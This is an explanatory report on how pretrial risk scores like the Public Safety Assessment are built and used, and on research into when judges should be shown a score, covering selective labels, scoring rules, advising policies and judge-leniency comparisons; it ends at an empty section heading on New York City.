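# When to show judges an algorithm's risk score: human and algorithmic strengths in pretrial release decisions

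## The release decision, the risk score and the choice of when to show it

In the United States, a person jailed after an arrest usually sees a judge within a day or so. The judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody has proved the charge yet, so the decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court and avoid new arrests before trial. A missed court date or a new arrest counts as pretrial misconduct. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely misconduct is if the defendant is released.

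Judges usually see the risk score in every case. Because judges and algorithms make mistakes on different defendants, the score can correct some decisions and make others worse. Some researchers have therefore proposed showing it only where it is likely to help.

### The first appearance

The hearing has several names, and "first appearance" is the plainest. It usually takes place within 24 hours of arrest, except on weekends, according to the treatise chapter *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*. Officials other than judges can preside. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) lists magistrates, clerk magistrates, hearing officers and justices of the peace among those who set bail ("judge" is shorthand for all of them). They often spend only a few minutes on a case, and most give a brief oral ruling.

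Harris County, Texas, used to be an extreme case. Hearing officers there saw up to 45 people in a row by video, spending one to two minutes on each, and often told them not to speak. In 2015 the officers departed from the preset bail amount for the charge in fewer than one in five cases. A 2019 settlement replaced that system for misdemeanors, and a ruling has since upheld the new policy, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*.

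In Kentucky, a judge can make the first release decision by telephone. Staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), the judge gets the police citation, the defendant's criminal history in and out of the state, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation.

The law limits what all this information is for. A court cannot punish someone at this stage, so any restriction has to serve a narrower purpose. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) names two: getting the person back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public. Statutes then list particulars for the judge to consider, such as the nature of the offense, the defendant's ability to pay, employment and personal ties. The judge should pick the least restrictive option that will do the job, according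 to the National Center for State Courts in NCSC's *Release Decisions*. There are broadly four:

- Release on one's own recognizance. The defendant promises to return and deposits no money.
- Release on non-financial conditions, such as supervision.
- Money bail. The court names a sum, and the defendant stays in jail until someone posts it. A commercial bond company may post it for a fee, generally 10 to 15 percent of the amount, which the defendant never gets back.
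- Detention without bail, where state law allows it.

Cash bail often works as detention, though it looks like a form of release. *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2017) reports that nine in ten of the felony defendants in jail before trial in 2009 had bail set but had not paid it. North Carolina courts have deliberately set bonds higher than defendants could afford to hold people they think dangerous, according to the UNC School of Government's *Pretrial Preventative Detention in North Carolina*. This works badly when a dangerous defendant is rich enough to pay.

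The options available to judges also differ between states. Illinois has abolished money conditions and sharply restricted who is eligible for detention, as Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*.

Setting cash bail is different from sending a defendant to jail, and studies that treat the two as the same will mislead. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomized trial of risk scores, the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", the local name for release on recognizance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that some defendants with cash bail pay it and leave, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

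### From criminal record to recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) illustrates how a pretrial score works because its formula is public and short enough to calculate by hand, although its publisher forbids this to avoid arithmetic mistakes. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed the tool from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions and sets out the point system in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The tool uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. It does not use race, gender or place of residence.

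Each of the three scores, for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest, uses a different subset of the nine factors. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year.

| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
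| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total (maximum possible) | 4 (7) | 7 (13) | 2 (7) |

A conversion table turns each of the first two totals into a score from 1 to 6 and the third into a yes-or-no "violence flag". If the same man had been 23, his new-arrest total would have been 5 instead of 7.

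To turn the scores into a recommendation, each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organization that now publishes the PSA, calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix in *How the PSA Works*. Dane County uses a fixed formula that combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond. The recommendation reflects both the forecasts and a local policy choice about how much risk is acceptable, so the same man with the same scores could get different recommendations in two counties. The judge may override the recommendation in either county.

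The formula doesn't include the reason the defendant missed court, but a judge can ask whether he was in hospital or hiding. Facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm are the judge's private information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in judging, gives expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples. It also describes noise, which is anything that sways a decision but carries little information about risk, such as demeanor or the judge's own fatigue. An algorithm isn't affected by this noise, but it lacks the private information. This is the basic reason to expect complementary strengths, with judge and algorithm each more accurate on different cases.

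### How good the scores are, and who uses them

The standard measure of a score's accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen released defendant who committed misconduct had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the score ranked every such pair correctly.

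*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, covering work up to the end of 2018. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tools included the PSA, and the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The field commonly labels an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and 0.71 or more "excellent". These labels are generous, because if you pair a defendant who fails on release with one who doesn't, a tool at 0.71 still ranks the two in the wrong order about 29 times in 100. That is well above chance, but there is plenty of room for a judge who knows something the tool doesn't to improve on its ranking.

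The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks defendants. A tool could rank them well while overstating everybody's risk by half. Few validation studies report calibration, which is whether a forecast of 30 percent comes true about 30 percent of the time.

The usual estimate of how common the tools are comes from a 2019 survey, in which about two thirds of responding counties used one. More recent evidence is patchier but does not suggest a decline. In January 2026, *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026) counted 23 states besides Hawaii whose bail laws provide for risk assessment. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that adopted the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, three of them with a 2026 start date. Federal courts have their own tool.

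### Two kinds of mistake, and outcomes nobody sees

A false positive is a defendant whom the judge or algorithm treats as risky but who would not commit misconduct if released. A false negative is one whom they treat as safe but who would. In the Dane County study, a false positive is a person who got cash bail but would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond.

A risk score produces false positives and false negatives only after someone sets a cutoff and classifies everyone above it as risky. Lowering the cutoff increases false positives and reduces false negatives. No one can choose the cutoff from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how bad an unnecessary jailing is compared with a crime or a missed hearing.

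Counting the errors is an even harder problem. Courts learn whether a defendant commits misconduct only if the defendant is out of jail, so nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects both building a risk score and testing it against judges.

Some made-up numbers show how. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 20 of them give the judge some visible reason for alarm that the records omit. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 16 commit misconduct. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will put the risk for this kind of record at 16 in 80, or 20 percent. But suppose 12 of the jailed 20 would also have committed misconduct. Then the true rate for the group is 28 percent, and for the people in jail it is 60 percent. Anyone who looks only at the algorithm's 20 percent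 will conclude that the judge jailed 20 fairly safe people for no reason, when in fact the judge had picked out the right ones. (The mistake can run the other way too, if what alarmed the judge was noise.)

Experimenters often avoid the problem by using only defendants who were released, so that every case has a known outcome. The sample then leaves out the people whom judges found most worrying. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) used a risk model from an earlier experiment whose training data covered 47,141 released defendants, of whom 29.8 percent violated their release terms.

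### Scoring a forecast

When a person or an algorithm gives a percentage rather than a yes or no, one needs a way to grade it. Write *p* for the forecast, as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* for the outcome, 1 if misconduct occurs and 0 if it does not. Two rules recur in the experiments:

- Linear score = 1 − |*y* − *p*|
- Quadratic score = 1 − (*y* − *p*)²

If the forecast probability of misconduct is 30 percent and misconduct occurs, the error is 0.7, so the linear score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30 and the quadratic score is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If no misconduct occurs, the error is 0.3 and the scores are 0.70 and 0.91.

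The rules differ in their averages. Suppose the right figure is 30 percent, and compare the honest forecaster with one who rounds down to zero.

| Forecast | Average linear score | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second forecaster scores better under the linear rule, despite forecasting 0 when the true risk was three in ten. Under that rule, the best forecast is 0 for any true risk below one half and 1 for any true risk above it. The quadratic rule gives the best average score when the forecast equals the true risk, so it is the better test of whether people's probabilities are accurate. The linear score is easier to read, as an average miss, but it could improve simply because people's forecasts have become more extreme. A result is more convincing if it holds under both rules.

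### Showing the score in some cases

Openness is one reason to show the score every time. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires all nine factors and all three scores to appear on each assessment report, and a defense lawyer would presumably want the same. If showing the score never did any harm, there would be no reason to withhold it.

Showing a judge the risk score may do harm, because a judge whose own estimate was right can shift towards a score that is wrong. An advising policy is a rule for when to show the human the advice, meant to prevent such shifts. The simplest version depends on the type of case, using only facts on record. In Noti and Chen's version, the person first reads the case and makes an unassisted prediction. The policy then uses that prediction, the case description and the algorithm's score to decide whether to show the score. If the person sees the score, they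 may revise their prediction to any value or keep it. Otherwise, the unassisted prediction stands.

Choosing when to show judges the score is different from letting an algorithm decide some cases itself, though both divide cases into two groups. Kentucky uses the second approach alongside its ordinary hearings. Under a protocol that became mandatory in 2017, pretrial staff must release defendants who are scored as low or moderate risk and charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, without a judge reviewing the case. Under an advising policy, a human makes the final decision in both groups, and a judge who does not see the score can still read the criminal record used to calculate it.

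To hand a class of cases over to an algorithm, it is enough to know that the algorithm does better on them than judges do. This is not enough when the algorithm only advises, because the judge may ignore a good score or follow a bad one. The value of advice is the expected reduction in the error of the judge's final decision when the score is shown, and it can be negative.

No single kind of study can establish which cases benefit from showing the judge the score. Theory can identify the cases that should benefit, given assumptions about what the judge and the algorithm each know, but it can't establish how often those assumptions hold. Court records cover real judges deciding real cases, but they are subject to the selective labels problem. A natural experiment, in which a rule supplies recommendations for one group of defendants but not for a similar group, can isolate the effect of a recommendation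 on decisions, provided the two groups would otherwise have been treated similarly.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can record what participants thought before they saw the advice, and so measure whether it helped in each case. But the participants are often online workers reading short descriptions, and their decisions don't affect anyone's liberty. In a randomized trial in a court, a real judge makes the decisions, and researchers randomly select which hearings include a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a trial can measure how much the score changes the judge's error rate, even though selective labels still prevent researchers from measuring the error rate itself.

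## Theory: which cases gain from advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's forecast as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, so two defendants with the same record always get the same forecast. They write the judge's forecast as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is private information and *ε* is noise. Whether the judge beats the algorithm on some kind of case depends largely on whether *U* improves her forecast more than *ε* worsens it.

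Suppose, as an invented example, that the record puts the risk of misconduct at 30 percent in both theft cases and driving cases. In theft cases the judge can learn a lot by asking questions. Half the defendants have a true risk of 10 percent and half have 50 percent, and she can tell which is which. In driving cases questions reveal little, and the true risks are 25 and 35 percent. The algorithm forecasts 30 percent for everyone, so it misses by 20 points in theft cases and by 5 in driving cases. The judge uses everything she knows correctly, but noise typically throws her off by 10 points in both kinds of case. She is therefore more accurate than the algorithm in theft cases and less accurate in driving cases.

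If the noise is 25 points instead, the algorithm is more accurate on both, while at 3 points the judge is more accurate on both. So the judge and the algorithm won't always have complementary strengths. Real judges may also weigh the recorded facts badly.

Even a very noisy judge can improve the forecast. If the judge's forecast has 25 points of noise, someone who started from the algorithm's 30 percent in a theft case and moved about 40 percent of the way towards that forecast would typically miss by about 16 points, compared with 20 for the algorithm alone and 25 for the judge alone. But it is difficult to find the right weight for each forecast.

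### Why confidence is a poor guide

One tempting shortcut is to trust whichever of the two is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can backfire even when both are perfectly calibrated. Here is a small invented case of the problem, with 100 defendants:

| Judge's forecast | Algorithm's forecast | Defendants | Of whom commit misconduct |
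|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The judge and the algorithm are both calibrated. The judge forecasts an 80 percent chance of misconduct for 50 defendants, of whom 40 commit it, and a 40 percent chance for the other 50, of whom 20 do. The same numbers hold for the algorithm. If each classifies every defendant with a forecast above 50 percent as risky, each classifies 70 defendants correctly.

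In the 20 cases where the forecasts disagree, the 80 percent forecast is the more confident one because it is further from 50 percent. Following it gets all 20 wrong, leaving 60 correct in total. Averaging the two forecasts also gets 60 right. But anyone with past records of the outcomes and both forecasts would notice that misconduct doesn't occur when the forecasts disagree, and would get 80 right.

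The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, there is some situation in which it does worse than the less accurate party alone. The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, since nothing the other party knows could change that forecast; 95 percent isn't enough. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other only catches obvious errors, but a pretrial tool with an AUC around 0.7 will rarely be certain enough to catch them.

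This is a worst-case result, and the bad situations may be rare, but its practical lesson still seems right. Peng and colleagues find that successful ways of combining forecasts rely on either independent errors or data on how the parties' forecasts relate to each other and to outcomes. A judge and an algorithm that use the same criminal record do not make independent errors, so a court would need the data.

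### Two rules for when to advise

Researchers have used two different rules for deciding when to show a score, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

The accuracy rule is to show the score when the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than the human. Noti and Chen used this rule to train their advising policy. They labeled each human prediction from an earlier experiment "advise" if the algorithm had come closer to the outcome than the person, and "do not advise" otherwise.

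Under the value rule, a judge sees the score when the value of advice is positive. That value depends partly on how the judge responds to the advice.

An invented example shows how the rules can conflict. A judge and an algorithm each classify 100 defendants as safe or risky, and they disagree on 30. The algorithm is right in 18 of those cases and the judge in 12, so the accuracy rule favors showing her the score. If she adopts 60 percent of the good advice and 70 percent of the bad, the score corrects 10.8 of her decisions and introduces 8.4 errors, a net gain of 2.4 correct decisions. If she still adopts 60 percent of the good advice but 95 percent of the bad, the score introduces 11.4 errors, a net loss of 0.6, even though the algorithm is more accurate than she is.

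The reverse can also happen, as in the last row here:

| Algorithm right, out of 30 | Good advice adopted | Bad advice adopted | Corrected | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 70% | 10.8 | 8.4 | +2.4 |
| 18 | 60% | 95% | 10.8 | 11.4 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 80% | 30% | 9.6 | 5.4 | +4.2 |

In the last row, the algorithm is usually wrong when it disagrees with the judge, but she is good at recognizing when it is right. Under the accuracy rule, she would not see the score and would make 4.2 fewer correct decisions than if she did.

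A judge might adopt bad advice more readily than good if she feels least sure of herself when relying on private information, such as a defendant's explanation that seems true but that she cannot check. The algorithm is most likely to be wrong in those cases because it lacks that information.

If a judge adopts good and bad advice at the same rate, the two rules agree. The accuracy rule is therefore a decent approximation for people who can't tell good advice from bad, but it misleads for people who adopt one kind more often than the other. The rules also agree for an imaginary policy that knows every outcome in advance. It would show the 18 good pieces of advice, hide the 12 bad ones and gain 10.8. Noti and Chen included such a policy, called "Omniscient", in their experiment to see how much better a policy could get. Real policies have to work with kinds of cases where the algorithm is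 right only some of the time.

Percentage predictions add a further complication, because a judge can move part of the way towards the score. Suppose the true risk is 30 percent, the judge's unassisted prediction is 20 and the score is 50. The judge is closer, so under the accuracy rule she should not see the score. But if she saw it and moved a third of the way towards it, her prediction would be exactly right. If she moved two thirds of the way, to 40, she would be no more accurate than before, and moving any further would make her less accurate.

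### How a score can make a judge worse

A judge who used the score perfectly could never be worse off on average for seeing it, since she could always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds on this to split the effect of advice into two parts. The first is the marginal value of the algorithm's information, which is what it adds to what the human already knows and is never negative. The second is a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

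The marginal value can be very different from the value of the algorithm on its own. A weaker tool that draws on evidence the judge doesn't have may help much more than a highly accurate tool that only contains information the judge already has.

The bad habit Amin and colleagues study is double-counting. Suppose 30 percent of defendants commit misconduct, which is odds of 3 to 7, and a history of missed court dates doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46 percent. A judge who has read about the missed dates already estimates the risk at 46 percent. The score reflects the same missed dates and also comes to 46 percent, so she should keep her estimate. But if she treats the score as fresh evidence, she will double the odds again, to 12 to 7, or 63 percent.

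How much this matters depends on the overlap, the share of the algorithm's information that is redundant given what the human knows. In their model:

- With low overlap, the human gains from even a weak algorithm.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the human worse, and withholding it is best until it becomes good enough.
- With high overlap, advising is never the best arrangement. The human should decide alone while the algorithm is weak, and the algorithm should decide alone once it is strong.

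In all three situations, a sufficiently good algorithm does best without the human, assuming the human never learns to use it better. Where the law requires a judge, the only choice is whether to show the judge the algorithm's advice.

It is unclear how much pretrial scores overlap with what judges already know. A judge could find all nine inputs to the PSA in the file, which suggests a high overlap. But few judges know how strongly a fact such as a pending charge predicts a new arrest, and that kind of knowledge is most of what the score adds.

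Besides double-counting evidence, people can misuse advice by giving it too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too little to an algorithm's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. If underreaction is the usual mistake, the case for withholding scores is weaker, because someone who moves too little in the right direction misses some of the benefit but is rarely worse off. People also put in less effort when the algorithm was confident. The best policy in the study let the algorithm decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to humans, who saw its prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing up the cases. The study's method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the algorithm's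 prediction. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the algorithm share evidence.

Reduced effort can make decisions worse even if the judge reasons flawlessly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision maker who sees advice and then chooses how much more to find out, which takes her own time or effort. The paper measures only the quality of her final decision, not the effort she puts in. In one example, a doctor believes that a patient has a 30 percent chance of a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a 10 percent chance of a severe one that it helps a lot, and a 60 percent chance of a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor runs tests. Advice can make her sure enough to skip them, and her decisions then get worse on average, but skipping the tests is still a sensible choice for her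 because it saves enough effort.

They also prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the available actions. This guarantee applies if the judge only needs to know whether the defendant will commit misconduct, but she loses it if she treats a missed hearing, a petty theft and a violent crime as different outcomes. Whenever some advice does harm, there is also a way to make it gradually more informative that first makes decisions worse and only later makes them better.

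### Estimating the value of advice

The value rule has a clean mathematical form, which Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues set out in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (2026). Let *x* be the recorded facts of a case, r₀(*x*) the expected error of the human's decision without advice, and r₁(*x*) the expected error with it. Then:

Value of advice = r₀(*x*) − r₁(*x*)

Suppose also that there is a budget *B*, the largest share of cases in which the human may see advice. A policy's overall error is the average of r₀ minus the value gained from the cases where it shows advice. Since the average of r₀ is the same for every policy, the best policy is the one that gains the most value. It ranks cases by value and shows advice from the top down until the budget is used up or the values turn negative. In the theorem, the cutoff is the larger of zero and the (1 − *B*) quantile of the values. If there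 is no need to limit how often the score is shown, *B* is 1 and the rule is to show it wherever it helps.

This is not the same as showing advice in hard cases. Take four equally common kinds of case, again invented:

| Kind of case | Error without score | Error with score | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | +15 points |
| B | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| C | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
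| D | 15% | 20% | −5 points |

Never showing the score gives an average error of 30 percent, and always showing it gives 27.5 percent. If the score can be shown in at most half the cases, the best policy is to show it in A and C, which gives an average error of 25 percent. Showing it in A and B, the two kinds of case that are hardest for the judge, gives 27.5 percent because the score increases the judge's error in B.

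Giacchetta and colleagues found the same pattern in data on people trying to spot fraudulent emails. People were right about 79 percent of the time without an algorithm's prediction and 76 percent with it. Showing the prediction only on the most uncertain emails never beat showing it on none. The researchers' own policy, limited to showing the prediction on 30 percent of emails, reached about 81 percent. That two-point gain over no predictions is only about four emails in a test set of 200, so the failure of the uncertainty rule is the more persuasive finding. In a task of labeling noisy photographs, showing the prediction every time raised accuracy from about 77 to 85 percent, and selecting cases added only about one more point.

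Their estimator calculates errors separately for each true answer. In bail terms, it would multiply the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct by the chance that the judge treats such a defendant as safe. It would then add the chance that a defendant won't commit misconduct times the chance that the judge treats such a defendant as risky. Doing this with and without the score gives r₀ and r₁. The separation is useful because a score might reduce false negatives while adding false positives, and an estimator that combines the two can obscure this.

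The harder problem is that nobody observes the value of advice in any single case. A judge either saw the score at a given hearing or didn't. Comparing hearings with and without scores can mislead badly: if judges ask for the score mainly when they are struggling, the hearings with scores will contain more errors even if the score helps. The value of advice is a causal effect, and estimating it takes assumptions. Giacchetta and colleagues list five, which translate to a court roughly as follows:

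- Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether the judge sees the score has nothing to do with how well she would decide.
- Every kind of case sometimes comes with a score and sometimes without.
- The error in the data is the one that really results from showing or withholding the score.
- A judge's decision depends only on what she sees in that case, and not on scores in other cases.
- The judges who see scores and the judges who don't come from the same population.

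Randomizing which hearings include a score satisfies the first two assumptions. The fourth looks doubtful. If judges learn from earlier scores, or pay more attention to advice when it is scarce, they will behave differently under a selective policy than they did in the data used to design it. Even if all five assumptions hold, court data lack outcomes for the people who were detained. This selective labels problem didn't arise with emails, and estimating a policy from court data requires dealing with it.

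Since the estimates will be imperfect, a court would want to know how badly things could go. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the policy's error exceeds the error from never advising by at most

√*b* × *e* − *t* × *b*

where *b* is the share of cases in which the policy actually shows advice, *e* is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the estimated values, and *t* is the cutoff. Suppose the policy shows the score in 25 percent of cases, its estimates are typically off by 10 points, and the cutoff is 4 points. The bound is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.04, or at most 4 extra errors per 100 cases. Raising the cutoff to 20 points, with the same share shown, would bring the bound down to zero.

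The bound holds because a policy can do worse than never showing advice only by showing advice that hurts. This happens only when the estimated benefit exceeds the true benefit by more than the cutoff. Showing advice rarely, and only when the estimated benefit is large, therefore limits the harm. Similarly, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most √(*b** + *b*) × *e*, where *b** is the share of cases in which the best policy would show advice. When both shares are 25 percent, this limit is about 7 errors per 100.

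These bounds have limited practical use because *e* measures the distance from values that nobody can observe, but they do give a good reason to start with a high cutoff.

### Advisers fitted to one person

The policy above suits the average decision maker, but an individual judge may be far from average. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) designs an adviser for one particular person. The person first makes a yes-or-no decision and states how confident she is. The adviser can then give no advice, or recommend the opposite decision and report its own confidence.

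The adviser needs a model of when a particular judge changes her mind. The model estimates *p*, the probability that she accepts advice that contradicts her, from her confidence and the adviser's. People tend to accept advice more often when the adviser is more confident relative to them, even if their own confidence is misplaced. To fit the model, the system would first have her work through practice cases and record her decisions, her confidence and whether she took the advice.

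The expected loss to the team from one piece of contradictory advice is:

*p* × (loss if she follows the advice) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if she keeps her own decision) + *α*

The last term, *α*, is the loss from using the judge's attention, meaning the time and trouble it takes her to think through a disagreement. If *α* is 0.1 and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, ten disagreements add up to the same loss as one error. The adviser gives advice only if the terms add up to less than the expected loss from silence.

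When both kinds of error are equally bad, advice is worth giving if *p* × (2*π* − 1) is greater than *α*, where *π* is the probability that the advice is right. Suppose the advice is 75 percent likely to be right and *α* is 0.1. If the judge accepts half of such advice, the benefit is 0.25 and the algorithm should show it. If she accepts only 15 percent, the benefit is 0.075 and the algorithm should withhold it, because she will probably spend time on the advice and then ignore it.

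If advice places no demand on the judge's attention, *p* drops out of the condition, and the adviser should speak whenever it is more likely than the judge to be right, which is the accuracy rule. This happens because the model lets acceptance depend on the two confidence levels but not on whether the advice is correct. The adviser therefore would not account for a judge who follows bad advice more often than equally confident good advice, like the one who adopts 95 percent of the bad advice.

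Whether the human accepts advice still affects what the adviser learns to recommend. The prototype, TeamRules, gives advice from a set of if-then rules and uses each rule's past precision as its confidence. Training starts with no rules, so the human makes every decision. It then repeatedly tries adding, removing or replacing a rule to reduce the team's loss. The adviser can end up less accurate overall than a standard algorithm but very good on the cases the human gets wrong.

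Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on heart disease, loan and employee-turnover data, with simulated humans. They compared it with a standard adviser, which was trained only to be accurate and gave advice in every case, and with versions of TeamRules that ignored whether the human would accept the advice, how much attention the advice would take, or both. Across the main settings, TeamRules added the most value and did not make the human's decisions worse. The standard adviser did the most harm, sometimes even when it was more accurate than the human. In one heart disease setting, the human was right 83 percent of the time and the standard algorithm 78 percent. The standard adviser made the human's decisions worse even when advice was assumed to take no attention, while TeamRules improved them or at least did no harm.

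In one case study, a simulated doctor diagnoses men with 90 percent accuracy and women with 60 percent, but is 97.5 percent confident about every patient. TeamRules was fitted to this doctor, and 65 percent of its advice that contradicted the doctor was about women, though most patients were men. It also learned to be more confident and more accurate about women, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice on women as the standard adviser's.

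In the other, missing a disease counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, and taking up the doctor's attention carries no penalty. TeamRules cut the average loss per patient by 0.122, and the standard adviser cut it by 0.002. Among patients with the disease, TeamRules cut it by 0.218 and the standard adviser by 0.081. But TeamRules was right in only 35 percent of the cases where it contradicted the doctor, and it increased the total number of errors by about 18 percent (the standard adviser increased them by 41 percent). Advice that is usually wrong can still reduce the loss because, when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worth following if it is more than 25 percent likely to be right.

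If officials decided that releasing someone who goes on to commit misconduct was three times as bad as jailing someone who would not, a well-designed adviser would recommend jail for many people who would have committed no misconduct, which would be an uncomfortable result in a bail court.

All the humans in these tests were simulated, with response patterns taken from earlier research. When Wolczynski and colleagues made the acceptance model less accurate, the added value fell, although the adviser still avoided most losses. Nobody has yet shown that a real judge behaves predictably enough for this to work, or would be willing to complete the practice cases.

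### Letting the judge go first

The policy of Giacchetta and colleagues uses only the recorded facts, so a court could decide before the hearing whether to show the score. TeamRules and the policy of Noti and Chen can be applied only after the human has made an unassisted prediction or decision, which gives them more information to use.

Suppose that, for some type of record, a judge leans towards jail half the time and towards release the other half. Showing her the score lowers her expected error by 10 points when she leans towards jail and raises it by 10 points when she leans towards release. The average effect is zero, so a policy based only on the record can gain nothing. If the policy also uses her first decision, it can show the score only when she leans towards jail, which lowers her expected error by 5 points on average. It can also skip the cases where she and the algorithm already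 agree, which were 70 of the 100 in the earlier example.

But an unassisted prediction can be hard to interpret. If the score is 40 percent and the judge predicts 5 percent, she may know something important or she may be tired. The result of Peng and colleagues implies that the two numbers alone are not enough, in general, to tell which. The policy has to be learned from past cases that include the judge's forecast, the score and the outcome, but courts normally record judges' decisions, not the forecasts they would have made before seeing a score.

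Stating a forecast also takes time. If it took an extra 30 seconds, it would add over 22 minutes to one of Harris County's old sessions of 45 hearings, not counting any time spent reconsidering. The attention cost in TeamRules doesn't include this time, because it applies only to disagreements. The extra time may be worthwhile. Noti and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which the people who predicted before seeing the algorithm's forecast were the most accurate.

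Judges may also draw conclusions from not being shown a score. Under the accuracy rule, a judge who gets no score could reasonably infer that the policy treats her forecast as reliable, and become more confident in it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm selects which facts about a case to reveal. When the decision maker also considers why she is seeing those facts, the best algorithm becomes more complex, and it may confuse people who don't consider why the facts were selected. Similarly, a judge who knows that a score was withheld under the policy may decide differently from a judge in a court that has no scores, so an r₀ estimated in the court without scores could be wrong for her.

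## Court records: where judges do better than the algorithm and where they do worse

In an invented example, we can assume that a judge's private information is as good as we like. To find out how good it is in practice, researchers compare real judges' decisions with an algorithm's. They first have to deal with the selective labels problem, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

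### Comparing judges when outcomes are missing

One simple approach is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out that judges' private information can badly bias estimates based on this assumption.

A better approach compares lenient judges with strict ones. In many courts a rotating schedule determines which judge hears a case, so defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges should therefore see similar defendants on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. This means lenient judges release many people of the kind that strict judges jail, and the outcomes of those releases are known. Economists often use such comparisons, and *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* is a practitioner's guide to them.

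Suppose that two judges each see 100 defendants (the numbers are invented):

| | Released | Commit misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 | 17% |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 20 with the highest risk scores | 70 | 8 | 11% |

Even a mediocre judge can lower her misconduct rate by jailing more people, so the strict judge's lower rate doesn't show that she predicts better than the lenient one. The fair comparison is between her and an algorithm that releases the same number of people. To get the last row, a researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and uses the risk score to jail 20 of them. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released, and 8 of them commit misconduct, compared with 12 of hers. By jailing 20 more people than the lenient judge, the strict judge prevented 6 cases of misconduct,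 and the algorithm would have prevented 10.

Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from strictness. If a judge ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm and overrides it only because she wants fewer people released, her misconduct rate will equal the algorithm's at her release rate. Any gap has to come from ranking people differently.

With the method in the table, a researcher can simulate jailing someone the lenient judge released, but not releasing someone she jailed, because the records don't show what that person would have done if released. Estimating that requires extra assumptions.

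### New York City: mistakes at the extremes

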